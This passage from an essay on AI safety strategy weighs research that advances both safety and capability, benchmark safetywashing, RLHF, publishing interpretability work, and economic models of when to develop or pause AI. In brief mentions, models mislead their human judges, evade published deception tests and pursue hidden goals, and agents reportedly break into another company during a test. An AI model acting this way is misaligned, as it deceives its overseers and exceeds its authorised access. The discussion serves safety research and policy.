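Some safety work also needs capable systems. One participant in the same discussion gave an example from image recognition. The features that small networks learn from handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those that larger networks learn from varied photographs mostly make sense. A researcher with only the small networks might have concluded that interpretability was hopeless.

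Soares replies to a stronger version of this argument, in which a researcher advances capabilities now and promises to stop before they become dangerous. He expects the field to have many more researchers by then, but too few years left for a long chain of research steps that must be done in order. He also thinks that several groups will probably make the same discoveries, secrets will leak, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to continue.

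### The case for minimal side effects

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes another argument against mixed research, one that doesn't depend on serial time. It starts from the observation that greater intelligence can make a model either safer or more dangerous. A more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes, but it can also do more damage if somebody misuses it or loses control of it. A person can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind, and Hendrycks and Mazeika think the same is true of AI.

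A capabilities externality is an increase in general capability that comes from safety work. A method that improves only a model's safety score has clearly helped. One that also improves capability may have increased the total risk, even if it achieves a higher safety score than the first.

So they want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, preferably without changing capability. In one of their examples, a model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by expressing the right amount of confidence, or by not saying things it believes to be false. Knowing more facts is ordinary capability, so they would have safety researchers work on calibrated confidence and honesty.

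They don't accept that safety researchers have to advance capabilities to study long-term problems. They argue that plenty of neglected problems can already be studied, and that the rest of the field will supply better models without safety researchers' help. This argument has become stronger since 2022, because a researcher who needs a capable model can now usually rent one. Renting doesn't help someone who needs a model more capable than any that exists. They also doubt that racing ahead is a good way to build AI responsibly, since it requires a large and lasting lead.

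Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure what a method does to its safety goal, then what it does to general capability. Since safety scores often rise with capability anyway, the useful quantity is the gain beyond the usual trend:

$$\text{differential gain} = \Delta s - b\,\Delta c$$

Here $\Delta s$ and $\Delta c$ are the changes in the safety and capability scores, and $b$ is the number of safety points that usually accompany one point of capability. If $b$ is 1.5, a method that adds 10 points of safety and none of capability has a differential gain of 10. One that adds 15 points of safety and 10 of capability has a differential gain of zero, because ordinary progress in capability would have brought the same safety improvement.

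The test is easy to run, and a funder could reasonably ask every applicant to run it. But it misses indirect effects. For example, a method might leave a model's test scores unchanged but make the model so much more pleasant to use that investment in AI rises. A strict rule against every side effect would also exclude some work whose benefits far outweigh its harms, so avoiding side effects is better as a default than as a requirement.

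### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

The test also depends on having a safety score that measures safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues checked this in *Safetywashing* (2024) for the benchmarks then in common use. They scored 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score.

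They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were the same, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark or measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
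| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer in conversation | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on scalable oversight | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
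| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 68% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on those benchmarks and announce progress on safety, which is the "safetywashing" in the paper's title.

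The formula used to measure a safety property can matter as much as which property researchers study. Researchers sometimes measure calibration with the Brier score, which combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy.

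These correlations compare different models, so they can't show whether a particular method makes one model safer. GPQA's high correlation is unsurprising because the benchmark consists of hard science questions. Its creators meant it for experiments on whether people can get truthful answers from a model that knows more than they do, which a model's raw score doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues' data show that verbal arguments predict correlations badly, a much narrower finding than their claim that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to machine-learning research.

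The study does give a useful reason to leave some problems alone. If a benchmark measures a real safety property and scores on it rise steadily with capability, the problem will probably shrink as models improve, so researchers can do more good on problems that stay the same or get worse.

Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that what a model knows is closely tied to its capability, but what it tends to do is not. The 26 models are now old, but later work supports the part about tendencies. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take harmful actions when working as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general capability. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, though, because a test that gave random scores would also have one.

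A different problem is that safety benchmarks often give conflicting results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same capability tended to rank models alike, while those meant to measure the same safety concept didn't. This doesn't necessarily mean the tests were badly built, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

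In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that three factors explained most of the differences between 192 models on eight safety benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A method could improve one of these without changing the others, so a single number for "safety" would be misleading.

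Agent benchmarks have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested four of them on up to 22 models. On one, R-Judge, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets a higher headline score than five of the 21 models that gave valid results. The study also shows how small samples can mislead. Two of the benchmarks seemed to trade off strongly across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02.

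Many benchmarks test models in situations unlike those in which they will be used. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 143 of the benchmarks it reviewed (68%) use single isolated exchanges with a model. A method that does well on these benchmarks may not help with an agent that works alone for a week. A researcher who claims a differential gain should therefore show it on several safety tests, using the same starting model each time, and at least one test should resemble the intended use.

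### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the best-known disputed case. A language model writes two answers to a request, and a person picks the better one. Researchers use many such choices to train a second model to score answers, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The resulting model is better at doing what people ask, which counts as alignment under some definitions and also makes it a much better product.

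In 2023, Christiano defended his part in this work by arguing that the simplest plausible alignment strategies involve people judging a model's actions and then training the model on those judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this would be impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems, such as models learning to mislead the judges. He also argued that more ambitious methods like debate need a way to learn from expensive human judgements, so somebody had to get the basic version working first.

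He thought the downsides were small, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He claimed only that research on RLHF is good when it addresses an important failure, not that all of it is.

Christiano's main critic in the discussion pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. ChatGPT had also started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its free, convenient chat window and a better underlying model.

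Each of them estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive. The last column below applies the break-even formula to those estimates, with the same invented starting point of 80%.

| Estimate | Time lost | Parallel chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work from 2017 to 2020 | A few days | 80.1% |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 80.1% to 80.5% |
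| The critic, for ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 80.9% to 81.9% |

So even on the critic's figures, the benefit would have to be only one or two percentage points. That is still a lot for one technique, and counting only the weeks omits some of what worried the critic most. More companies were now competing to build AGI, and the critic worried that this might make them less careful and harder to regulate.

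In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved erratically and was sometimes hostile. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic took this as evidence that RLHF made the difference between a product a company can sell and one it can't. Others blamed the behaviour on poor training data. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so its behaviour is weak evidence for either side.

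The benefits are open to question too. Christiano had expected the more ambitious methods to start working with fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. So for several years, researchers could build less on top of RLHF than he had planned. He considers this the strongest argument against the work's value, because researchers could have waited and studied something better suited to small models.

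The argument that RLHF would have happened anyway has to apply to its safety benefits as well as its commercial effects. If companies would have developed it two years later, the early work is responsible for only two years of each. The critic complained that some people had called their own work on RLHF important because nobody else would do it, and harmless because somebody else would.

On this evidence, early RLHF probably sped up AI capabilities by weeks rather than years, and it helped safety somewhat less than its developers hoped. Whether it was good overall depends on how much it helped later work on oversight, which nobody has measured.

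### Publishing interpretability results

The dispute over interpretability research is mostly about whether to publish it. Publishing lets separate groups build on one another's results, brings in newcomers and exposes mistakes. It also gives the results to the larger number of people who want to build more capable models.

An interpretability result could advance capabilities directly, inspire a better design, or help developers see sooner whether a change has worked. The usual example of a result inspiring a design is H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), introduced in December 2022. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to compare each word of a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. With H3's mechanism, doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the work. Its developers said they had drawn on Anthropic's research into induction heads,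 parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next.

It is unclear how much interpretability research has advanced capabilities. In 2023, one interpretability researcher said he knew of no advance from the field that had improved the best models. But *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits studies of attention with numerous fundamental improvements, and recommends methods with a clear path from analysis to better models. The disagreement is partly about what counts as interpretability, since those studies were often informal analyses by people trying to fix a model. If they count, interpretability has advanced capabilities more than its defenders acknowledged in 2023.

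Some people expect research that advances both safety and capabilities to be bad for safety on balance, because capabilities research is easier and employs more people, so it will use any shared insight first. The counterargument is that researchers working on an easy problem already have several ways to make progress and may not gain much from another, while one workable approach to a hard problem could help enormously. Both arguments seem sound, and which is stronger probably depends on the particular research result.

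One suggestion is to aim the research more narrowly. A general study of how transformers work may turn up mostly capability improvements if those are easier to find, while a study of how a model represents its goals is less likely to. But a narrow study can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for, and finding those is one of the main reasons to understand models thoroughly.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks what researchers choose to work on matters more than whether they publish it. In his view, if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wants a large, open field that values understanding models over improving their scores. He tells newcomers not to worry about advancing capabilities by accident, because a first project is very unlikely to do so.

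Soares would like researchers in different organisations to share results freely, on the condition that nobody uses them to advance capabilities. In 2023 he guessed that the field wasn't yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he accepted that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected a successful field to reach such insights before it solved alignment, and thought it would have to become more private by then. It is hard to know when that point is near, because a few discoveries probably account for most of the effect on both safety and capabilities, so a hundred harmless papers are little evidence about the next one.

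Publishing a safety test can also weaken it. If developers train their models to pass a published test for deception, the models may learn to avoid only the kinds of deception the test covers. Evaluators can therefore keep some tests private, even when the research behind them is public.

### A checklist for researchers and funders

Forecasts about mixed research are vague enough that people can reach whichever conclusion they prefer, and researchers usually prefer to continue. At least one person who gains nothing from the project should therefore answer these questions too.

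1. **Which failure would this prevent?** The answer should name the failure and who would use the result. "Better understanding of models" is too vague to set against a cost.
2. **Is the safety part on the critical path?** If it isn't, estimate the chance that the field would fail to do it in time anyway. When that chance is small, the work is worth very little calendar time.
3. **Would the capability part bring AGI closer?** Ask whether it removes a real bottleneck, how soon someone else would find it, and whether it would make a product much more attractive.
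4. **Does the answer use the same alternative for benefits and costs?** If others would have done the work next year, both shrink.
5. **Can the team get the safety benefit without the capability gain?** It may be able to use an existing model, or to publish a test without the training method that produced the best score.
6. **What do the measurements show?** Compare the same model before and after, on several safety tests and several capability tests, and subtract the usual trend.
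7. **Who needs the result?** Choose the smallest audience that would get most of the safety benefit.

Suppose a funder applies the list to three invented proposals.

| Proposal | Safety benefit | Effect on capabilities | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test for hidden goals in existing models | Direct, and other work depends on it | Very small | Fund it and publish the method, but keep some test cases private |
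| A way for weaker models to supervise stronger ones, which also improves their mathematics | Possibly large | Moderate, and companies are already working on it | Fund it if the supervision works on tasks without clear answers |
| A new design that is slightly easier to interpret and half as expensive to train | Small until many developers adopt it | Large, because it pays for more scaling | Decline, or ask for a version that studies existing designs |

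The second proposal is the hardest to judge. If the method helps only with mathematics, companies will pay for it, and the safety funder's money adds little. If it also works on hard fuzzy tasks, the funder is paying for something alignment needs and companies may find less profitable.

A researcher choosing an audience for her work can keep it secret, send a draft to people she trusts, post it on a forum for alignment researchers, release it as a preprint, or submit it to a conference. It makes sense to start with a small audience when she is unsure, because she can widen it later but can't make people forget what they have read. A post can spread much further than its author intended.

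Suppose that publishing a result widely would raise the chance of finishing the parallel part from 80% to 80.5%, while sharing it privately would raise it only to 80.3%. Suppose also that private sharing would bring AGI half a week closer, because some of what is shared leaks. On the earlier numbers, wide publication is better if it brings AGI closer by less than about two weeks, and private sharing is better otherwise. Most single interpretability results would bring AGI closer by much less than that, so publication is a reasonable default. A result that halved the cost of training could easily bring it closer by more, and a researcher who finds one should talk to a few experienced people before posting anything.

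## Whether faster or slower progress overall reduces risk

Economic growth, general research funding and pauses in AI development can all move the deadline much further than one research project can. They also change how long people live with other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so a delay that reduces the risk from AI can increase the risk from those dangers.

### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

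In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that slower economic growth probably improves the chance that AI turns out well. Growth gives more resources to everyone who works on AI, whether their designs are safe or not. He expected safe AI to need more mathematics and more insights that build on one another. Unsafe AI seemed to him easier to assemble from separate pieces and to improve with raw computing power, so extra people and chips would help it more. He preferred worlds where unsafe AI would arrive by default in 2055 instead of 2035.

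He thought deliberate attempts to slow the world economy would achieve very little and that many would be risky, so he didn't recommend them. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should take or pass up chances to help growth when they arise.

Suppose safety requires 20 years of serial research, and present staff would need 30 years to reach AGI. If capabilities work is perfectly parallelisable, the effect of growth depends on what it gives researchers.

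| What growth changes | Safety chain finishes | AGI arrives | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | year 20 | year 30 | 10 years |
| Both fields have 50% more researchers | year 20 | year 20 | none |
| Every researcher works 50% faster | year 13 | year 20 | 7 years |

Yudkowsky's argument applies when growth adds researchers. Katja Grace replied that growth without much population growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, and she effectively works for longer before a beginner replaces her. Grace gives the examples of robotic cars and more efficient coffee lids, which both leave people more time for other things.

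One reply is that faster work shortens a serial chain of research. This is true, but some products of economic growth, such as a better coffee lid, don't make anyone think faster. Growth also pays for more research. In US data from 1948 to 2014, research input grew more than three times as fast as productivity. The reply also leaves the point about computing power unanswered.

The argument matters much less if AGI is close. Raising growth from 2% to 3% a year makes an economy 34% larger after 30 years but only 5% larger after five. If AI research grew in line with the economy and had a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, the extra growth would make AGI that was five years away arrive about three weeks sooner.

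### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's argument chained together too many uncertain claims. He listed the claims it needs, including that the goals of a self-improving AI will determine the long-term future, that safety depends more than capabilities on insights that are hard to divide among people, and that growth's effect on AI research outweighs its other effects. Christiano couldn't see how anyone could give any of them more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance that all of them were true below 1%.

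Yudkowsky called this an "unpacking fallacy". Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. Before the moon landings, a sceptic could have listed dozens of things that supposedly had to go right, some of which turned out to be unnecessary. He thought one of Christiano's five items was irrelevant and two others were the same. He gave the remaining three odds in favour of between 5 and 10 to 1, between 2 and 4 to 1, and at least 10 to 1. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives a range of about 50% to 66%.

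Christiano replied that the argument would fail in many different futures, so nobody could break its failure down into a single chain in the same way. That is a fair answer, but it shows only that Yudkowsky's effect may be absent. To show that growth is good, Christiano needed an effect in the other direction. He argued that speeding everything up equally would be neutral, but that growth doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and speeds up wars and accidents less than one for one. With faster growth, he argued, the world would therefore go through fewer of these events before reaching any given technology.

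Suppose a major war has a 1% chance of starting each year, whatever the growth rate. If AGI is 40 years away, the chance of war before it arrives is 33%. If faster growth brings AGI forward by 10 years, the chance falls to 26%. But safety research that needs 35 years of serial work would finish before AGI only in the slower case. Which effect matters more depends on how many years of serial work the research needs, which neither man estimated.

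They also disagreed about how AI would take over. Yudkowsky pictured one system that improves itself very quickly, and he couldn't see how less poverty or terrorism would help with that. Christiano thought such a takeover was fairly unlikely, and he argued that better education and calmer politics would still make people more likely to delay a dangerous system. Yudkowsky asked how growth would lead to that better decision when it also left less time to think. He said the debate made him question his conclusion, though he didn't give it up.

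### Jumping ahead and going faster

In a 2014 essay, Christiano argued that general progress matters far less for the long-term future than people think. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, the next hundred years would have been much more pleasant, but roughly the same events would have followed a century early. He reasoned that almost all the dangers that could permanently change the future come from human activity, and that progress brings forward both those dangers and the means to deal with them. He considered changing which kinds of progress come first about ten times more important than speeding up progress in general.

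One commenter answered that the timing of asteroids, supervolcanoes and contact with aliens doesn't depend on human progress, so faster progress would leave civilisation better prepared for them. Christiano put the combined chance of these events at under 0.01% a year. Advancing progress by one year removes only one year of exposure, which lowers the total risk by at most 0.01 percentage points, even though the commenter was right that the risk adds up to about 10% over a thousand years.

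In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord argues that the case for advancing progress depends crucially on whether it also brings extinction forward. If everything else happens a year sooner but humanity ends on the same date, people gain an extra year at the most advanced level they reach, whereas they lose a year if the end also comes a year sooner. Ord thinks we know too little about how progress affects the date of extinction to rely on the case for general progress.

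These arguments are about a jump ahead, which left the chance of catastrophe unchanged in the earlier pandemic example. A lasting increase in speed instead shortens the gaps between events. The table uses the same 3% chance of catastrophe per unprotected year.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection in use | Chance of catastrophe in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 6 | year 10 | 11% |
| Everything goes twice as fast | year 3 | year 5 | 6% |
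| Only the danger comes twice as fast | year 3 | year 10 | 19% |

*Empowerment and catastrophic risk* argues that faster development would shorten the gap between when somebody could first design an engineered pandemic and when the technology and wealth to manage it exist. This works if development of the protection speeds up too. If the protection needs ten years of trials that nobody can hurry, faster progress makes the gap longer.

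### Beckstead's model

In 2015 Nick Beckstead, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the effect of getting advanced AI sooner. He used figures from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant in that survey gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for 5 percentage points of that.

Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.16 points a year. He assumed that safe advanced AI would make all of those risks negligible as soon as it arrived. If AI came five years sooner, people would therefore avoid five years of other risks, or about 0.82 points. To cancel that gain, the risk from AI would have to rise from 5 points to about 5.82, an increase of about 16%.

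| AI arrives sooner by | Other risk avoided | Rise in AI risk that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 points | 3.3% |
| 5 years | 0.82 points | 16.5% |
| 10 years | 1.65 points | 32.9% |

How much AI risk would have to rise to cancel the benefit of getting AI five years sooner depends heavily on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else. The figure is 2% for someone who thinks AI is three times as dangerous as all other risks together, and 59% for someone who thinks it is a tenth as dangerous.

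The model doesn't include an estimate of how much the risk from AI would rise. In one example Beckstead gave, 20 more years of safety research would reduce that risk from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of research lost would then add an average of 0.125 percentage points to the risk from AI but avoid 0.16 points of other risk, so faster AI would make people slightly safer.

But that average assumes that research reduces risk steadily. Suppose instead that the 20 years of research must be done in sequence and reduce the risk only once complete, and that AI would have arrived just as they finished. Bringing AI forward by five years would then lose the whole 2.5-point benefit and avoid only 0.82 points of risk, which reverses the answer even though the total benefit from research is the same.

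Beckstead had little confidence in the survey, and he guessed that its participants were unusually worried about catastrophes. He also noted that other risks are probably small now and will peak later. If AI arrives in 2050 and a dangerous kind of manufacturing in 2060, getting AI a few years sooner does not reduce the manufacturing risk, because AI would have come first anyway. He presented his result as a warning that it is uncertain whether faster progress raises or lowers risk, and it is best read that way.

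### Risk per year and risk per transition

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's terms for Beckstead's two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, so it accumulates over time. A step risk, also known as a transition risk, comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delaying the event reduces the step risk only if people use the time to prepare, and state risk keeps accumulating during the delay.

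Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, asked what faster technological progress does to the total. (This model is separate from Trammell's work on how many researchers can be useful at once.) They start with state risk alone. Let $A$ be the level of technology, $\dot A$ the speed at which it rises, and $\delta(A)$ the yearly risk of catastrophe at that level. Total risk is

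$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

and the chance that humanity survives is $e^{-X}$. Speed appears in the denominator, so moving faster through any range of technology means less time at risk there. If a civilisation needs 50 years to get through a stage with a yearly risk of 0.5%, its chance of surviving that stage is 78%. At twice the speed, the chance is 88%.

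In this model, stopping is the worst option, because a civilisation that stagnates at any fixed risk above zero is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. Faster progress may still raise near-term risk by bringing the dangerous stage sooner, so someone who cares mostly about the next few decades could reasonably want to slow down.

The result holds only if total risk over time is finite, so risk must eventually fall fast enough. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress can't change that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think good policy could make risk fall. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Risk would then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. If people also expect faster growth in future, survival is worth more to them now, which justifies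 stricter rules at each level of technology.

Their own counterexample shows what happens when policy doesn't respond. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's presentation of January 2025, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that improves on a fixed timetable:

$$\delta_t = A_t\,(1+t)^{-2}, \qquad A_t = (1+t)^k$$

If $k$ is 0.5, total risk is finite and the chance of survival is about 14%. If $k$ is 1.5, technology advances faster than policy, total risk is infinite, and the chance of survival is zero. A long chain of safety research behaves much like the policy factor, because it advances at the same rate however fast the rest of the economy grows. So if Yudkowsky is right that safety research is unusually serial, one of the assumptions behind the optimistic result fails.

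For transition risk, they let the yearly risk depend on speed as well:

$$\delta_t = \dot A_t^{\,\zeta} f(A_t, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is policy and $f$ says how dangerous each discovery is. If $\zeta$ is 1, each discovery carries the same risk however fast it comes, and speed has no direct effect on the total. If $\zeta$ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, unless policy improves in response. A $\zeta$ above 1 means that risky experiments are more dangerous at the same time than one after another. That seems plausible for AI, since people can learn from one powerful model before they build the next, and several companies racing at once have less chance to.

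When both state risk and transition risk exist, there is a speed that minimises the total risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that this speed is typically above zero and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that transition risk can make the best speed finite, though it stays positive as long as there is any state risk.

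The best speed may be positive but still slower than today's. Suppose that total risk at today's speed consists of 0.10 state risk and 0.05 transition risk, with $\zeta$ equal to 2. If $g$ is speed relative to today's, the total is $0.10/g + 0.05g$, which is smallest when $g$ is about 1.4. If transition risk is 0.20 instead, the best speed is about 0.7. The paper is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one for speeding up AI. AI may be mostly a transition risk, and it is a single technology, while the 2024 result is about accelerating all sectors together.

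It also matters whether the policy is set by a planner who balances safety against consumption for everybody or by companies racing for a market. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger from AGI depends on technical questions and also on market structure, resources and institutions, because these three affect how developers divide their effort between speed and safety.

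Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) uses forecasts from a large tournament to weigh the gains in health and income from more science against the engineered pandemics it might make possible. Science is clearly worth its risks if the remote chance that civilisation ends is left out. If that chance is included, the answer depends on how much people value the distant future and whether they believe the experts or the superforecasters, who disagreed widely. Better defences would improve the balance, but only if they are ready by the time the new pathogens are. The model is about biology, so it offers little guidance on whether to slow AI.

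### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Slowing only AI has little effect on economic growth and medicine otherwise, but it delays any contribution AI would have made to them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without superintelligence.

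He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

With a choice of date, the risk at launch starts at $p_0$ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate $r$. If $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), the best waiting time is

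$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the expression gives a negative number. The formula produces these waits:

| Risk if launched now | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

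Waiting is pointless if research is very slow, and very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary, so the best wait is longest at speeds in between. The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. At 20% risk and 10% progress, the formula gives an immediate launch for somebody with eight years left and a four-year wait for somebody with 60.

The short waits come mainly from the death rate of 2.5% a year. If the goal is humanity's survival, only other extinction risks count against waiting, not ordinary deaths. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed those risks against the risk of launching. In that model, it is better to wait as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch from another year of research exceeds the chance of some other catastrophe that year. With Beckstead's figure of 0.16% a year for other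 catastrophes, a starting launch risk of 20%, and research that cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, the wait is about 24 years, compared with eight months under Bostrom's formula for the same AI.

The 24-year figure is a poor basis for planning, because research might not keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year. But the comparison shows how much the result depends on whether future generations count. In the preface to his forum version, Bostrom says he left the perspective that counts them for later work, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

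Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, test it in confinement and use it to help with the research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, before work slows again as the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

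This plan suits safety work that needs the real system and can be shared among many people or AI agents, but it suits a long chain of conceptual steps much less well. Bostrom puts fundamental alignment science mostly in the final, very slow phase, so a pause of a year or two wouldn't be enough to finish it, and hurrying towards AGI would leave fewer years to work on it beforehand. His plan is sound only if AI researchers can complete the remaining steps during the pause.

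A date fixed in advance is also worse than a rule that responds to evidence. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its real risk of causing catastrophe. If that risk stayed constant, a system with an 80% risk would almost never pass five tests in a row, while one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time and one with a 10% risk 59% of the time. Such tests catch terrible systems but can't tell fairly dangerous ones from safer ones, and the decision may depend on that distinction.

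### The critics

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Other readers attacked the way Bostrom counts lives. Bostrom allows that his probability of doom could also stand for the share of people who die at launch. One reader noticed that, under the first model, killing 97% of humanity today would therefore be acceptable if the other 3% got 1,400 years each. Most people would consider this monstrous, but it gives an average of 42 years per person, against 40 otherwise.

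This objection shows that adding up life-years isn't a complete morality. It is weaker against the claim that delay leads to more deaths, which doesn't depend on accepting such a bargain. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another reader objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but pointed out that people care about their ageing parents too, which favours an earlier launch. He also said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct. A supporter thought the paper useful because it makes people consider the billions alive now, whom a pause could harm by delaying medical advances.

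Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. People might impose one too early, find it pointless and refuse to pause later when it would help. Work could move to military programmes or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI could leap forward when the pause ended, and the world would have had no chance to get used to the steps in between. A short pause might become a permanent ban. He most favours having a leading developer use up its lead on precautions, though he thinks present leads are only a few months. A company three months ahead that stops for a year therefore postpones the deadline by about three months, unless its rivals stop too.

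### The 2026 pauses and an extra year or two

Häggström had counted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the accelerationists. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. He has called for "an extra year or two".

Two extra years would help some safety projects much more than others. The table assumes that the deadline has a 6% chance of arriving each year, that the delay pushes it back by two years whenever it would have come, and that work continues throughout.

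| Length of the project | Chance of finishing in time | With two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 88% | 100% |
| 8 years | 61% | 69% |
| 25 years | 21% | 24% |

An extra year or two therefore helps a lot with finishing tests, monitoring and repairs that researchers already know how to build. It also helps a programme like the eight-year one on hidden goals, though less. It hardly changes the chance of completing Soares's 25-year chains, so people who think those are necessary have reason to want a much longer delay.

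The gain also depends on what stops. Suppose nobody trains a new frontier model for a year.

| Safety work | During the year |
|---|---|
| Working out a precise definition of a hidden goal | Continues and gains the whole year |
| Building tools that read goals from existing models | Continues |
| Planting flaws in existing models and repairing them | Continues if the rules allow small training runs |
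| Checking whether repairs work on larger models | Stops once researchers have tried the largest existing one |
| Studying failures that appear only in more capable models | Can't begin |
| Research done by AI agents | Continues only if the rules let the agents run |

In the six-year version of the hidden-goals programme, only the last two years need larger models. A year's pause near the beginning would therefore postpone the deadline without delaying the programme, but a pause near the end might delay both by a year and gain nothing.

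The pauses so far have been much shorter. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

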